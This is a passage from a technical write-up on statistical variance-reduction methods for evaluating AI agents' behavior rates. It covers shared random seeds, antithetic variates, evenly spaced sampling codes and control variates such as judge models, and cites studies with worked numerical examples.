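Sharing schedules adds almost no work once the environment supports it, so an evaluator can do it without a pilot and calculate the paired standard error afterward. A pilot is mainly useful for deciding in advance how many episodes to run. One as large as Sakib's takes 1,024 episodes for one agent, while sharing schedules saves about 1,250 episodes in the running example.

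### A training study with shared faults

Sakib measured the luck share in a simulated back office. The agent, a small model (Qwen3.5-2B), used 13 tools to handle requests such as changing an address or refunding an order, and a program compared the final records with the correct ones. Each eligible tool call had a 25 percent chance of one of five faults: a temporary error, a rate limit, an outage lasting the whole episode, an out-of-date reading or a truncated list. About three quarters of episodes had at least one fault.

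For agents trained with these faults, the luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 at the start of training and 0.44 to 0.53 at the end. A separate calculation gave similar results, with shared schedules lowering the variance of reward differences by 34 percent for the untrained model and by 51 to 55 percent for two trained versions. In an early version of the simulator, the luck share was only 0.03. That version assigned faults by the order of the calls, so the same call could get different faults in two runs once their call orders differed. It also had other defects that could have lowered the figure. Sakib chose the final mix of faults to produce a sizable luck share, so other environments may have much lower ones.

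Sakib mainly wanted to find out whether sharing faults improves training. In the reinforcement learning method used, the model attempts each task eight times, and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. An attempt may score well only because it met fewer faults. Sakib therefore compared three pairs of training runs. In one run of each pair, all eight attempts shared a fault schedule, and in the other, each attempt had its own.

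Before all but one of the runs, Sakib registered a criterion for success. Averaged over the course of training, sharing had to raise the success rate on validation tasks by at least 3 points, and all three pairs had to favor it. The study missed this criterion under both kinds of noise:

- **Tool faults:** the average gain was 3.7 points, but the three pairs gave gains of 5.4, −0.2 and 5.9.
- **Grading errors:** when the grader marked 10 percent of correct results as failures, the gain was 0.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.9 to 3.3.

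At the end of training, the agents that had shared tool faults succeeded in 66.8 percent of faulty test episodes, compared with 61.8 percent for the others. The difference before rounding was 5.1 points, and the differences within the three pairs were 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. This favors sharing, but the evidence is weak because there were only three pairs and their results varied so much.

Sakib also measured the variance of the gradient, the estimated direction in which training adjusts the model's weights. At eight checkpoints, sharing the randomness lowered this variance by 21 to 30 percent under grading errors and by 40 to 63 percent under tool faults. These figures have no error bars, and the checkpoints come from only two training runs.

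Less noisy reward differences don't guarantee a less noisy gradient. Sakib gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability, and the grader marks a right action as a failure 10 percent of the time. Sharing one grading draw across all eight attempts in a group lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450, but raises the variance of the gradient from 0.002615 to 0.005845. The gradient's variance rises because one bad draw turns every success in the group into a failure, which makes the update zero.

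This counterexample doesn't affect an evaluation, which only averages score differences and never computes a gradient. The variance formula, the labels for faults and the pilot table all apply to evaluations too. The 5.1 points do not, because they measure how well agents performed after training, not the precision of a comparison. In training, just over half of the groups with shared tool faults had eight identical rewards and so taught the model nothing, compared with about 13 percent of groups with separate faults. But in an evaluation, identical scores within a pair are useful because they lower the variance of the difference.

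### When a seed covers a whole training run

Correlations can be much higher when the seed controls more than the environment. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used an economic simulator in which a government and 100 households learn their behavior through reinforcement learning. For each of three government goals, Sharma ran economies with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds. Across the three goals, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for economic output and from 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality.

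The table shows the estimated effects of a basic income when the government aimed for both high output and low inequality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth inequality | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income inequality | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
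| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

All three intervals exclude zero only when the analysis is paired, and the one for income inequality barely does. Both analyses use the same 44 runs, so their estimates are the same. For wealth inequality, the independent analysis would need about 21 times as many runs to match the width of the paired interval.

Each of Sharma's seeds controlled both a whole training run and the test that followed. Sharma suggests that runs with the same seed tended to settle on similar tax policies, with or without a basic income, which would explain the high correlations. A seed that only sets the faults in a test of two finished agents controls much less. In Sakib's simulator, the correlation between two runs of one agent under the same schedule is the luck share, which was at most 0.63 for any agent at the end of training. Sharma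 also warns that the gain shrinks when much of the randomness lies outside the seed's control.

### Simulated users

Changing the language model that plays the user can affect the result more than updating the agent does. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the agent fixed and found mean rewards from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that an agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet in the user's role. Both arms therefore need the same version of the user model, with the same instructions.

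A shared seed can also fix any user traits that the simulation draws before the conversation starts. *COMPASS* (2025), a test of agents that plan under constraints, randomly chooses how quickly the user reveals requirements, whether the user trusts the agent's suggestions, and which of nine conversational styles the user has. If both agents get the same draws, neither gets more of the difficult users.

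Once the agents' messages differ, the simulated user may reply differently in each arm even with the same seed, because the user model's token probabilities depend on the conversation so far. Some of this difference is realistic, since a person would also answer two agents differently.

But *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) showed that the simulated user may also turn into a different person. Suppose the instructions describe the user only as a 30-year-old man, and he talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. A coach's language couldn't change how fit a real person was before the conversation.

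In symbols, let L be the traits in the instructions, X the user's other traits and Y the outcome. The average outcome with agent a is

E[Y | a, L] = Σ E[Y | a, X, L] × P(X | a, L),

where the sum runs over all possible values of X. In a randomized trial with people, the last term would be P(X | L), the same for both agents. When it depends on the agent, the comparison is biased, and running more pairs doesn't help.

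Lin and colleagues looked for this bias by asking about things that a conversation shouldn't change. Simulated users discussed a book or film with an agent instructed to be either positive or negative about it. The users then answered questions about their race, citizenship and politics, and whether they had heard of the title before. Their answers often differed substantially between the two agents, although two small models showed little difference for films. These agents had opposite instructions, so a minor update would probably cause less drift.

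Adding detail to the user's description often reduced the drift. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users about further traits, picked one answer at random from the two arms, and wrote it into the instructions for both arms. Questions closely related to the task worked best. In a separate survey experiment, adding general facts such as income and education at first made the drift worse for several models. In the conversations with agents, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no improvement.

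Another option is to take the important decisions away from the user model. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test where agents run online shops for a simulated year. A fixed program decides what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. This removes a large source of noise, but the agent's own sampling is still random, and four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their five runs but not in others. Fan and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that differences in results come from the agent rather than from chance. In a behavioral evaluation, a program could likewise decide when the user refuses permission or repeats a demand, and leave only the wording to the user model.

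## Antithetic variates: balancing repeated runs of one agent

When two agents share random draws, their luck cancels in the difference between their results. An evaluator estimating one agent's behavior rate can instead make luck cancel between repeated runs of that agent. Antithetic variates are pairs of runs in which the second uses 1 − U wherever the first uses U. If U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U. Each run, taken alone, is therefore an ordinary run, and the average of the two still estimates the right mean.

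Hammersley and Morton (1956), in *A new Monte Carlo technique*, introduced the method. In one of their examples, 16 times the work cut the variance by a factor of four million. The gain from a single pair depends on the correlation ρ between its two results, Y and Y′. If each has variance σ²,

Var[(Y + Y′)/2] = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

If a single run has variance σ², the mean of two independent runs has variance σ²/2. A correlation of −0.3 between the runs reduces the variance of the mean by 30 percent, while a positive correlation increases it.

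In the earlier example of exponential waiting times with a mean of 10 minutes, a draw of 0.9 gave 23.0 minutes. The opposite draw of 0.1 gives 1.1 minutes, and the two times average 12.0 minutes. Over all draws, the correlation within such pairs is 1 − π²/6, or −0.64, so pairing removes 64 percent of the variance.

The covariance can't be positive if raising any one draw always moves the result in the same direction. The proof is the one for shared draws with the sign reversed, because f(1 − U) never rises with U if f(U) never falls. Without this condition, the second run can add no information. For example, if the result depends only on how far U is from one half, both runs give the same result. *A farewell to the use of antithetic variates in Monte Carlo simulation* (2009) argues that the method only balances the average of the inputs, since U and 1 − U always average one half.

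### The limit for a yes-or-no behavior

Suppose an agent shows a behavior on a task with probability p, which is at most one half. The covariance between two runs is the probability that both show the behavior, minus p². The first term can't be less than zero, so the covariance can't be less than −p². Dividing by the variance p(1 − p) gives the most negative correlation possible:

ρ = −p/(1 − p).

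When a behavior occurs at a rate p of at most one half, the correlation between two paired runs can be no lower than −p/(1 − p). At a rate of 50 percent this limit is −1, and a pair that reaches it has no sampling noise because exactly one of its runs always shows the behavior. At 10 percent the limit is −0.11, so pairing removes at most 11 percent of the variance, and at 1 percent it removes at most about 1 percent. Above one half, the limit is −(1 − p)/p.

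These limits apply to each task separately, so the overall rate doesn't determine the possible gain. The table shows the three earlier ways of reaching an overall rate of 10 percent. The last two columns give N times the variance of the measured rate with two runs on each of N tasks.

| Rates on individual tasks | Sampling noise of one run | Most that pairing can remove from it | Variance × N, independent runs | Variance × N, best possible pairs |
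|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 10% | 0.09 | 11% | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| A fifth at 50%, the rest at 0% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| A tenth at 100%, the rest at 0% | 0 | nothing to remove | 0.090 | 0.090 |

In the second row, only task noise remains. Perfect pairs within each arm would therefore leave almost no variance in a comparison on shared tasks, if the update affects all tasks alike. In the first row, they would still remove only about 11 percent of the variance.

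### Why opposite token noise rarely gives opposite behavior

Reaching these limits requires draws that push the behavior in a consistent direction, and a model's token draws generally don't. Take the earlier agent whose first action is "ask", "read" or "search" with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and suppose the behavior occurs exactly when it asks. Under inverse transform sampling, the order of the tokens on the line decides what happens:

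- **"Ask" comes first.** It covers 0 to 0.5, so exactly one of the two runs asks. The correlation is −1.
- **"Ask" is in the middle.** If "read" comes first, "ask" covers 0.3 to 0.8. Both runs ask whenever U is between 0.3 and 0.7, or 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for independent runs. The correlation is +0.6, and pairing raises the variance by 60 percent.

The model and the behavior are the same in both cases. The order of tokens in a real vocabulary has little to do with what they lead to, so the correlation could be positive or negative.

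The Gumbel-max rule avoids positive correlations for one-token answers, but the gain can be small. Suppose V tokens are equally likely and half of them count as the behavior. One run selects the token with the highest draw and the other the token with the lowest. The two tokens always differ but are otherwise unrelated, so the correlation between the runs is only −1/(V − 1), or −0.11 with ten tokens.

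In a long episode, the two runs soon contain different text. The 500th draw may then determine a file name in one run and a word in an apology in the other, so reversing the draw has no systematic effect on behavior. The correlation between the runs is therefore probably near zero.

*Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) tested reversed Gumbel noise in a search for how many bits to use for each layer of a language model. The compressed model's prediction error rose from 15.61 to 15.97. Changing only the random seed moved it between 15.57 and 15.98, so the test shows no benefit but doesn't establish harm. Opposite noise works better in diffusion models, which turn continuous random noise into images. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports negative correlations between the results of opposite starting noise.

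In an agent evaluation, reversing the environment's draws is more promising than reversing the draws that pick tokens. If one draw sets how insistent the simulated user is, reversing it pairs a pushy user with a patient one, and pushier users may well elicit more of the behavior. If each tool call fails when its draw is below 0.25, reversing the draws ensures that the same call can't fail in both runs. The agent's sampling is still independent, so pairing can't remove a larger fraction of the sampling noise than the luck share, and the limit of −p/(1 − p) still applies.

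### Spreading several runs evenly

For rare behaviors, balancing more than two runs raises the limit on how much variance can be removed. If a behavior occurs at rate p, an average of Kp out of K runs show it, and the variance is lowest when the actual number is always Kp rounded up or down to a whole number. At a rate of 10 percent, balancing two runs can remove at most 11 percent of the variance and balancing five can remove 44 percent. Balancing ten can remove all of it, if exactly one run in every set of ten shows the behavior.

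Stratifying the first decision can approach this limit. For K runs, the evaluator divides the interval from 0 to 1 into K equal parts and draws one number from each. With ten runs and the probabilities above, exactly five runs ask, three read and two search. The rest of each run is sampled independently. If the behavior follows asking 2 percent of the time, reading 10 percent and searching 30 percent, its overall rate is 10 percent, and fixing the split removes 12 percent of the sampling variance. If the behavior occurs only after a search, and then half the time, fixing the split removes 44 percent. Stratifying never increases the variance.

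Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, extended the idea from one decision to a whole response. A single number U, the code, selects every token. If "read" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and U is 0.62, the sampler selects "read" and rescales U's position within that stretch:

(0.62 − 0.5)/0.3 = 0.4.

The value 0.4 then selects the next token, and so on. Each complete response occupies a stretch of the line equal in length to its probability. For K runs, the sampler uses evenly spaced codes, all shifted by the same random amount and wrapped around at 1. Statisticians call such points quasi-random. Each code on its own is uniformly distributed, so each response is an ordinary sample from the model. The runs can also proceed in parallel.

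Evenly spaced codes work well if the responses that show the behavior fill a few long stretches of the line. If those responses are scattered over thousands of tiny stretches, the codes hit them almost at random, and an unlucky pattern can increase the variance. Vilnis and colleagues estimated a model's average translation and summarization scores on single inputs, repeating each estimate 100 times. Evenly spaced codes always gave a lower standard deviation than independent sampling. With about 16 samples it was half as large, and independent sampling would need about 64 samples to match that precision.

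Later studies mostly measured whether diverse answers help a model solve problems. In *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) took a majority vote over 40 answers to each school mathematics problem. Evenly spaced codes raised accuracy by 4.75 points for one model and 3.25 for another. The researchers ordered the vocabulary at random and suggest that grouping tokens by meaning might work better. For an evaluator, the ideal order would group tokens that lead to the behavior being measured.

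*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often at least one of K attempts solves a puzzle. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this rate can't exceed Kp, or 100 percent if Kp is above 1. Evenly spaced codes came close to this ceiling and matched independent sampling with 25 to 47 percent fewer attempts. The paper doesn't report the variance of the success rate, but when Kp is below 1, the ceiling can be reached only if no two attempts ever succeed together, which is also the condition for the lowest possible variance.

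The models tested had at most 2 billion parameters and wrote at most 280 tokens. Agent episodes are much less favorable to this method. With ten codes spaced a tenth apart, two runs can't share text once its probability falls below a tenth, which may happen within the first sentence. After that, even spacing has little effect, so for an agent it amounts to stratifying the first few choices.

Sampling without replacement, which never draws the same response twice, is a related but less suitable method. It changes the probability of each response, so the evaluator has to reweight the scores, and Li and colleagues note that such weights often have high variance. It also helps little with agents, because their long episodes almost never repeat word for word.

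As with ordinary repeats, the evaluator should average a balanced set into one score per task before calculating the standard error. Balanced runs can't show directly how often ten ordinary runs would include at least one with the behavior. If the behavior occurs in 10 percent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten runs is 65 percent when the runs are independent, but up to 100 percent when they are balanced. Balanced runs are therefore useful for finding an example of a rare behavior.

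The translation and summarization results show that balanced runs can make an average score more precise, but no published study appears to have measured whether antithetic or evenly spaced draws do the same for an estimate of an agent's behavior rate. Researchers who compare language models, such as Corvelo Benz and colleagues, share noise between the models instead of balancing repeated runs of one model.

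### A misleading use of the name

Some papers use "antithetic" for shared draws. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. They estimated how probable a response is by masking random parts of it, then compared the estimates from the model in training and a reference model. They used the same masks for both models and called this antithetic sampling.

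This is common random numbers, and their proof that it lowers the variance assumes a positive correlation between the two estimates. Without shared draws, the variance of the score they needed rose from 2.2 to 2,184. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) repeats the name and wrongly credits the gain to negative correlation. An evaluator who took the name literally and gave the two models opposite draws would probably make the comparison noisier.

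### Combining opposite and shared draws

An evaluator with four runs per task can try to use both techniques. Each arm runs once with U and once with 1 − U, giving scores A and A′ for one arm and B and B′ for the other. The estimated shift is (B + B′)/2 − (A + A′)/2. If all four scores have variance σ² and the correlations are symmetric, its variance is

σ²(1 + ρ_within − ρ_same + |ρ_cross|),

where ρ_within is the correlation between opposite runs of one arm, ρ_same is the correlation between the arms under the same draws, and ρ_cross, here negative, is the correlation between the arms under opposite draws. The first two correlations help if they have the intended signs. The cross term hurts: if A and B tend to rise together, A and B′ tend to move in opposite directions, which adds noise to a difference.

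If ρ_within is −0.1 and ρ_same is 0.1, either technique alone removes 10 percent of the variance. But if ρ_cross is −0.3, using both raises the variance by 10 percent.

The combination is antithetic pairing applied to the paired difference, B − A. It improves on shared draws alone only if the difference under U and the difference under 1 − U are negatively correlated. They may not be, even when both agents respond to every draw in the same direction, because the difference between the agents may rise over part of the range of U and fall over another. The table applies this to the running example, where agent A shows the behavior when U is below 0.10 and agent B shows it when U is below 0.12.

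| Design of the four runs | Variance of the estimated shift |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0978 |
| Opposite draws within each arm | 0.0856 |
| Shared draws between arms | 0.0098 |
| Both | 0.0096 |

Adding opposite draws to shared ones reduces the variance by only 2 percent. This is because the paired difference is itself a rare event, with a rate of 2 percent, so the −p/(1 − p) limit on negative correlation applies to it.

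*Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* (1975) found that neither technique, nor the two combined, is always best, even in simulations of simple queues. It proposes using pilot runs to choose among them.

Schruben and Margolin published a rule in 1978 for experiments with more arms. The analyst splits the arms into two groups, giving every arm in the first group the draws U and every arm in the second group 1 − U. The rule is for orthogonally blockable designs, in which the split leaves the effects of interest balanced between the groups (Crenshaw, 2014, *Statistical analysis under the Schruben-Margolin correlation induction strategy*).

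Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new model, each with and without a warning in the prompt. One group contains the old model without the warning and the new model with it, and the other group contains the remaining two arms. Each group has one run of each model, so the error from their shared draws cancels in the average effect of the update. The two groups' opposite errors also make the overall behavior rate more precise. But the rule makes it harder to tell whether the warning changes the effect of the update, because that requires comparing one group with the other. If the draws work as intended, this comparison is noisier than with independent runs, and sharing the same draws across all four arms is better for it.

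In language models, evenly spaced codes rely on inverse transform sampling. Gumbel-max sampling couples similar models more reliably, but it doesn't use a single code that the evaluator can space evenly. For a small update, sharing Gumbel-max draws between the arms is safer.

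## Control variates: correcting scores with cheaper measurements

A control variate is a second measurement that is correlated with the score and has a known average. Unlike sharing or balancing random draws, using one doesn't require control over the draws. If the correlation is positive and the second measurement is above its known average in a sample, the score is probably too high as well, and the evaluator can subtract the expected excess.

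### Subtracting a known deviation

Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 2,000 tasks but can run a new agent on only 200 of them, picked at random. The new agent shows the behavior on 15 percent of the 200. The old agent has already attempted the whole pool, and it showed the behavior on 10 percent of all the tasks but 13 percent of these 200. The sample probably contains too many tasks that elicit the behavior, so 15 percent is probably too high. If each extra percentage point in the old agent's rate on a sample predicts an extra half point in the new agent's, the corrected estimate is 15 − 0.5 × (13 − 10) = 13.5 percent.

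In general, let Y be the score, C the control and μ the control's mean. The corrected score is

Y − b(C − μ).

The term C − μ averages zero, so the correction doesn't change the mean of the score for any fixed b. The variance becomes

Var(Y) − 2b Cov(Y, C) + b² Var(C),

which is smallest when b = Cov(Y, C)/Var(C), the slope of the regression line of Y on C. With this b, the remaining variance is (1 − r²)Var(Y), where r is the correlation between the score and the control. A negative correlation works as well as a positive one.

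| Correlation r | Variance that remains | Episodes that match 1,000 uncorrected ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 190 |

Because the variance reduction depends on r², weakly correlated controls help little. A correlation of 0.5 between two arms halves the variance of their difference, but a control that has a correlation of 0.5 with a score removes only a quarter of the score's variance.

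A poor choice of b only makes the result less precise, but a wrong μ biases it. If the old agent's 10 percent came from an earlier, milder pool of tasks, the correction would push the new agent's rate too low, and running more episodes wouldn't remove the bias.

### The cost of estimating b

Evaluators rarely know the best b and usually estimate it from the same runs they want to correct. Lavenberg and Welch (1981), in *A Perspective on the Use of Control Variables*, examined what this costs. With n runs and q controls, the variance relative to the uncorrected average is

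(n − 2)/(n − q − 2) × (1 − R²),

where R² is the fraction of variance that the controls explain together. Szechtman (2003), in *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation*, restates the result and notes that it assumes scores and controls that jointly follow a bell curve. Yes-or-no scores don't, so the factor is only a guide for behavioral evaluations.

With 50 runs, estimating b raises the variance by about 2 percent for one control and 71 percent for 20. Rearranging the formula shows that controls reduce the variance overall only if R² is above q/(n − 2), so those 20 controls would have to explain about 42 percent of the variance to break even. *Efficiency of Multivariate Control Variates in Monte Carlo Simulation* (Rubinstein and Marcus, 1985) also reports good results with relatively few controls.

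Estimating b from the same runs can also bias the corrected average slightly. The bias shrinks as n grows, and an evaluator can largely avoid it by splitting the runs into groups and correcting each group with a b estimated from the other groups.

### When the control's mean is unknown

The control's mean, μ, is often unknown, but the control is cheap to measure. The evaluator can then measure the control on N episodes, obtain the expensive score for a random n of them, and use the control's average over all N in place of μ.

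The N episodes include the n, so the two control averages partly move together. The variance of their difference is Var(C)(1/n − 1/N), and its covariance with the average score is Cov(Y, C)(1/n − 1/N). The best b therefore stays the same, and the corrected average has variance

Var(Y)/n × [1 − r²(1 − n/N)].

If N equals n, the correction does nothing. If N is ten times n, it gives nine tenths of the variance reduction that a known mean would give.

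Suppose a judge model grades 2,000 episodes and flags 216 of them, or 10.8 percent. People then label a random 200 of the episodes.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see the behavior | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| People do not see it | 5 | 171 | 176 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

On the 200 episodes, the human rate is 12 percent and the judge's rate is 13.5 percent, 2.7 points above the judge's rate on all 2,000. The covariance is 0.11 − 0.12 × 0.135 = 0.0938. Dividing it by the judge's variance, 0.1168, gives b = 0.80. The corrected rate is 12 − 0.80 × 2.7, or 9.8 percent.

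The correlation in this table is 0.84, so the variance factor is 1 − 0.71 × 0.9 = 0.36. The standard error falls from 2.3 to 1.4 points, as though people had labeled about 560 episodes instead of 200. The judge flags too many episodes, but this doesn't bias the result because the correction uses only the difference between two averages from the same judge.

### Measured savings in human labels

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, tested this design on win rates, which measure how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. They used about 33,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 models, and about 3,360 from MT Bench, covering six. The controls were preferences from GPT-4 and from three reward models, which are smaller models trained to predict which answer people prefer. The table shows the average reduction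 in human labels needed, across all pairs of models with at least 100 labels.

| Source of the control | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM after further training | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork after further training | 24.8% | 12.6% |

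Zhou and colleagues did the further training on human choices about other models, excluding the model under test. The best result, 24.8 percent, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5.

These savings are values of r², so they assume that the control's mean is known exactly. Zhou and colleagues checked them by repeatedly drawing small sets of labels and measuring the error. The results matched the predictions almost perfectly, but the target was the human average over the same fixed set of comparisons, for which the judge's mean is exact. An evaluator who wants the rate for a wider population gets a saving close to r² only if judged comparisons far outnumber human labels.

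The same method can reduce calls to an expensive judge. When GPT-4 replaced the human labelers, the three reward models reduced the number of GPT-4 judgments needed by 14 to 23 percent on Chatbot Arena and 15 to 19 percent on MT Bench.

### Prediction-powered inference

Many recent papers use this correction under the name prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The original version takes the judge's average score on a large unlabeled set and adds the average of human score minus judge score on a small labeled set. This is a control variate with b fixed at 1. If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation below 0.5, this makes the estimate noisier than one based on the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, estimates b from the data, which avoids this problem in large samples.

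Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied PPI++ to agent safety, using 568 agent conversations from the R-Judge benchmark that experts had labeled safe or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 65.5 percent unsafe, 13 points more than the experts did, and its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate was as precise as one from 143 expert labels without a judge (the formula above gives 140). Handling the five application areas separately raised that equivalent from 143 to 157 labels.

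The interval from the judge's verdicts alone was much narrower, but it seldom contained the true rate. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, saw the same problem when they compared translation systems. The 95 percent intervals from one language-model metric alone contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Combining the metric with human scores brought that figure close to 95 percent, and the intervals were still narrower than with human scores alone.

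Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels before relying on a normal approximation, and Gao and colleagues found that the usual test can produce too many false positives when there are few labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected judge scores are better than human labels alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true rate. Correction is also more complicated when earlier results determine which comparisons people label next, a problem that *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses for model rankings.

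### Why a judge saves few agent episodes

A judge can grade an episode only after it has run, so the design in the worked example needs fewer human labels but still needs 2,000 complete episodes. Long episodes may cost more than the labels.

Let an episode cost e and a human label h, and treat judge calls as free. The total cost is Ne + nh. For a given precision, this is lowest when

N/n = √[r²h / ((1 − r²)e)],

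as long as this ratio is at least 1. The table uses the judge from the example, with r² = 0.71, and compares the best design with labeling every episode.

| Cost of an episode | Episodes per human label | Saving in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 of a label | 7.1 | 50% |
| 1/4 of a label | 3.2 | 27% |
| Same as a label | 1.6 | 5% |
| 2.5 labels or more | 1 | none |

Even this accurate judge saves almost nothing when running an episode costs as much as having a person label it. If an ordinary program scores the episodes, as in many tests of file access or tool use, there are no human labels to save.

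### Controls that could save episodes

To save episodes, a control must be measurable on a task without a complete run of the new agent. There are several candidates.

| Control | What each extra task requires | What the control can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores of other models | Nothing new | How tempting the task is |
| Runs of a cheaper model | One cheap episode | How tempting the task is |
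| Probe of internal activations | The new agent reads the task | How the new agent tends to react to the task |
| Truncated run | The first few steps of an episode | The same, plus the effect of early random choices |

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It could estimate the chance of misbehavior before the agent acts, but the evaluator needs access to the model's internals.

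Measurements taken before an episode starts can explain only task noise. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the tasks elicit the behavior half the time, task noise makes up 0.04 of a total variance of 0.09. Even using each task's true rate as the control would therefore remove only 44 percent of the variance. Using one earlier run per task by an agent with the same rates removes 20 percent, because that run has its own sampling noise. Averaging ten such runs per task raises this to 40 percent.

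Technology companies use earlier measurements in the same way when they test website changes. Their method, CUPED, corrects each user's result using that user's behavior before the test. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary regression makes this correction reliably even when the true relationship isn't linear.

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier models' scores as controls for new language models. The method arranges the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Earlier models have nearly complete rows, while a new model has scores for only a few prompts. An algorithm fills the gaps by combining the earlier models' scores, so its predictions for the new model can follow one earlier model on mathematics and another on creative writing. It predicts the scores for each group of prompts without using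 the new models' scores in that group, and the evaluator uses these predictions as a control.

On five text-generation benchmarks, this made confidence intervals up to 30 percent narrower, the same effect as roughly doubling the number of scored prompts. A prompt that the evaluator skips takes almost no compute, because the new model never runs on it.

*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the control's mean from earlier evaluation rounds. Its controls are prompt features, which an organization may have recorded for many more prompts than it can use in the current round. The earlier mean is suitable only if the current prompts come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

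In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined 60 real trials of a robot arm with hundreds or thousands of cheaper simulated ones. The simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent when the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, by over 20 percent when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was −0.05.

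With the best b, the formula would predict savings of about 48 and 34 percent for the first two cases. Badithela and colleagues fixed b at 1 and used conservative intervals that are valid for any sample size, which probably explains most of the gap. They also tried a published control-variate interval, but it could contain the true average less often than intended.

An evaluator can use a pilot to estimate how much truncated runs could save. Suppose the first steps cost a tenth of an episode, and a score based on them correlates at 0.6 with the final result. The best plan is then to start 2.25 episodes for each one finished, which reduces total cost by only 10 percent. With a correlation of 0.8, the best plan is to start four for each one finished, which saves 32 percent. A probe costs less per task, so it could be worthwhile even with a weaker correlation.

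Chance events inside an episode can also serve as controls, and *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) gives the same formula for agents that play games.

### Gains that overlap

Running the same tasks in both arms leaves little to gain from controls that predict how tempting each task is. The table uses the earlier case in which a fifth of the tasks elicit the behavior half the time and the update changes nothing. The control is each task's exact rate of the behavior, whose mean is known.

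| Design | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 0.18 |
| Separate tasks, with the control | 0.10 |
| Shared tasks | 0.10 |
| Shared tasks, with the control | 0.10 |

Pairing and the control variate remove the same 0.08 of task noise, so adding one to the other removes no more of it. In the running example, the task part is only 8 percent of the paired variance, so even a control that perfectly predicted the update's effect on every task could remove at most that 8 percent.

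Pairing is a control variate, with the old agent's score as the control and b fixed at 1. If the old agent has already run on far more tasks than the new one, the evaluator can choose a better b. In the running example, with a correlation of 0.5, the best b is 0.54. The variance then falls from 0.098 to 0.079, and the new agent needs about 1,550 episodes instead of 1,925. If both agents have run only on the same tasks, changing b gives no gain, because the evaluator's only estimate of the old agent's mean is its average on those tasks.

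In a paired comparison, the control has to predict the difference between the arms. Gao and colleagues show that the fraction of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. They also measured how much the variance reduction from controls overlaps with that from pairing. For Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, giving each system separate texts instead of shared ones raised the variance by 56 percent with human scores alone, but by 33 percent when automatic metrics served as controls. Pairing still helped in nearly every comparison across their six data sets.

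A judge's scores can also guide which episodes people label, but this removes some of the same variance as using the scores as a control. The evaluator sorts episodes into bins by judge score, labels the same fraction of each bin, and averages the bins' human rates, weighted by bin size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the two methods together on three sets of human preferences. Without bins, correcting with the judge's scores reduced the mean squared error by 5 to 38 percent. With ten bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced it by only a further 1 to 3.5 percent. Estimating a separate b for each bin raised the error by 3 to 9 percent, because each bin had too few labels.

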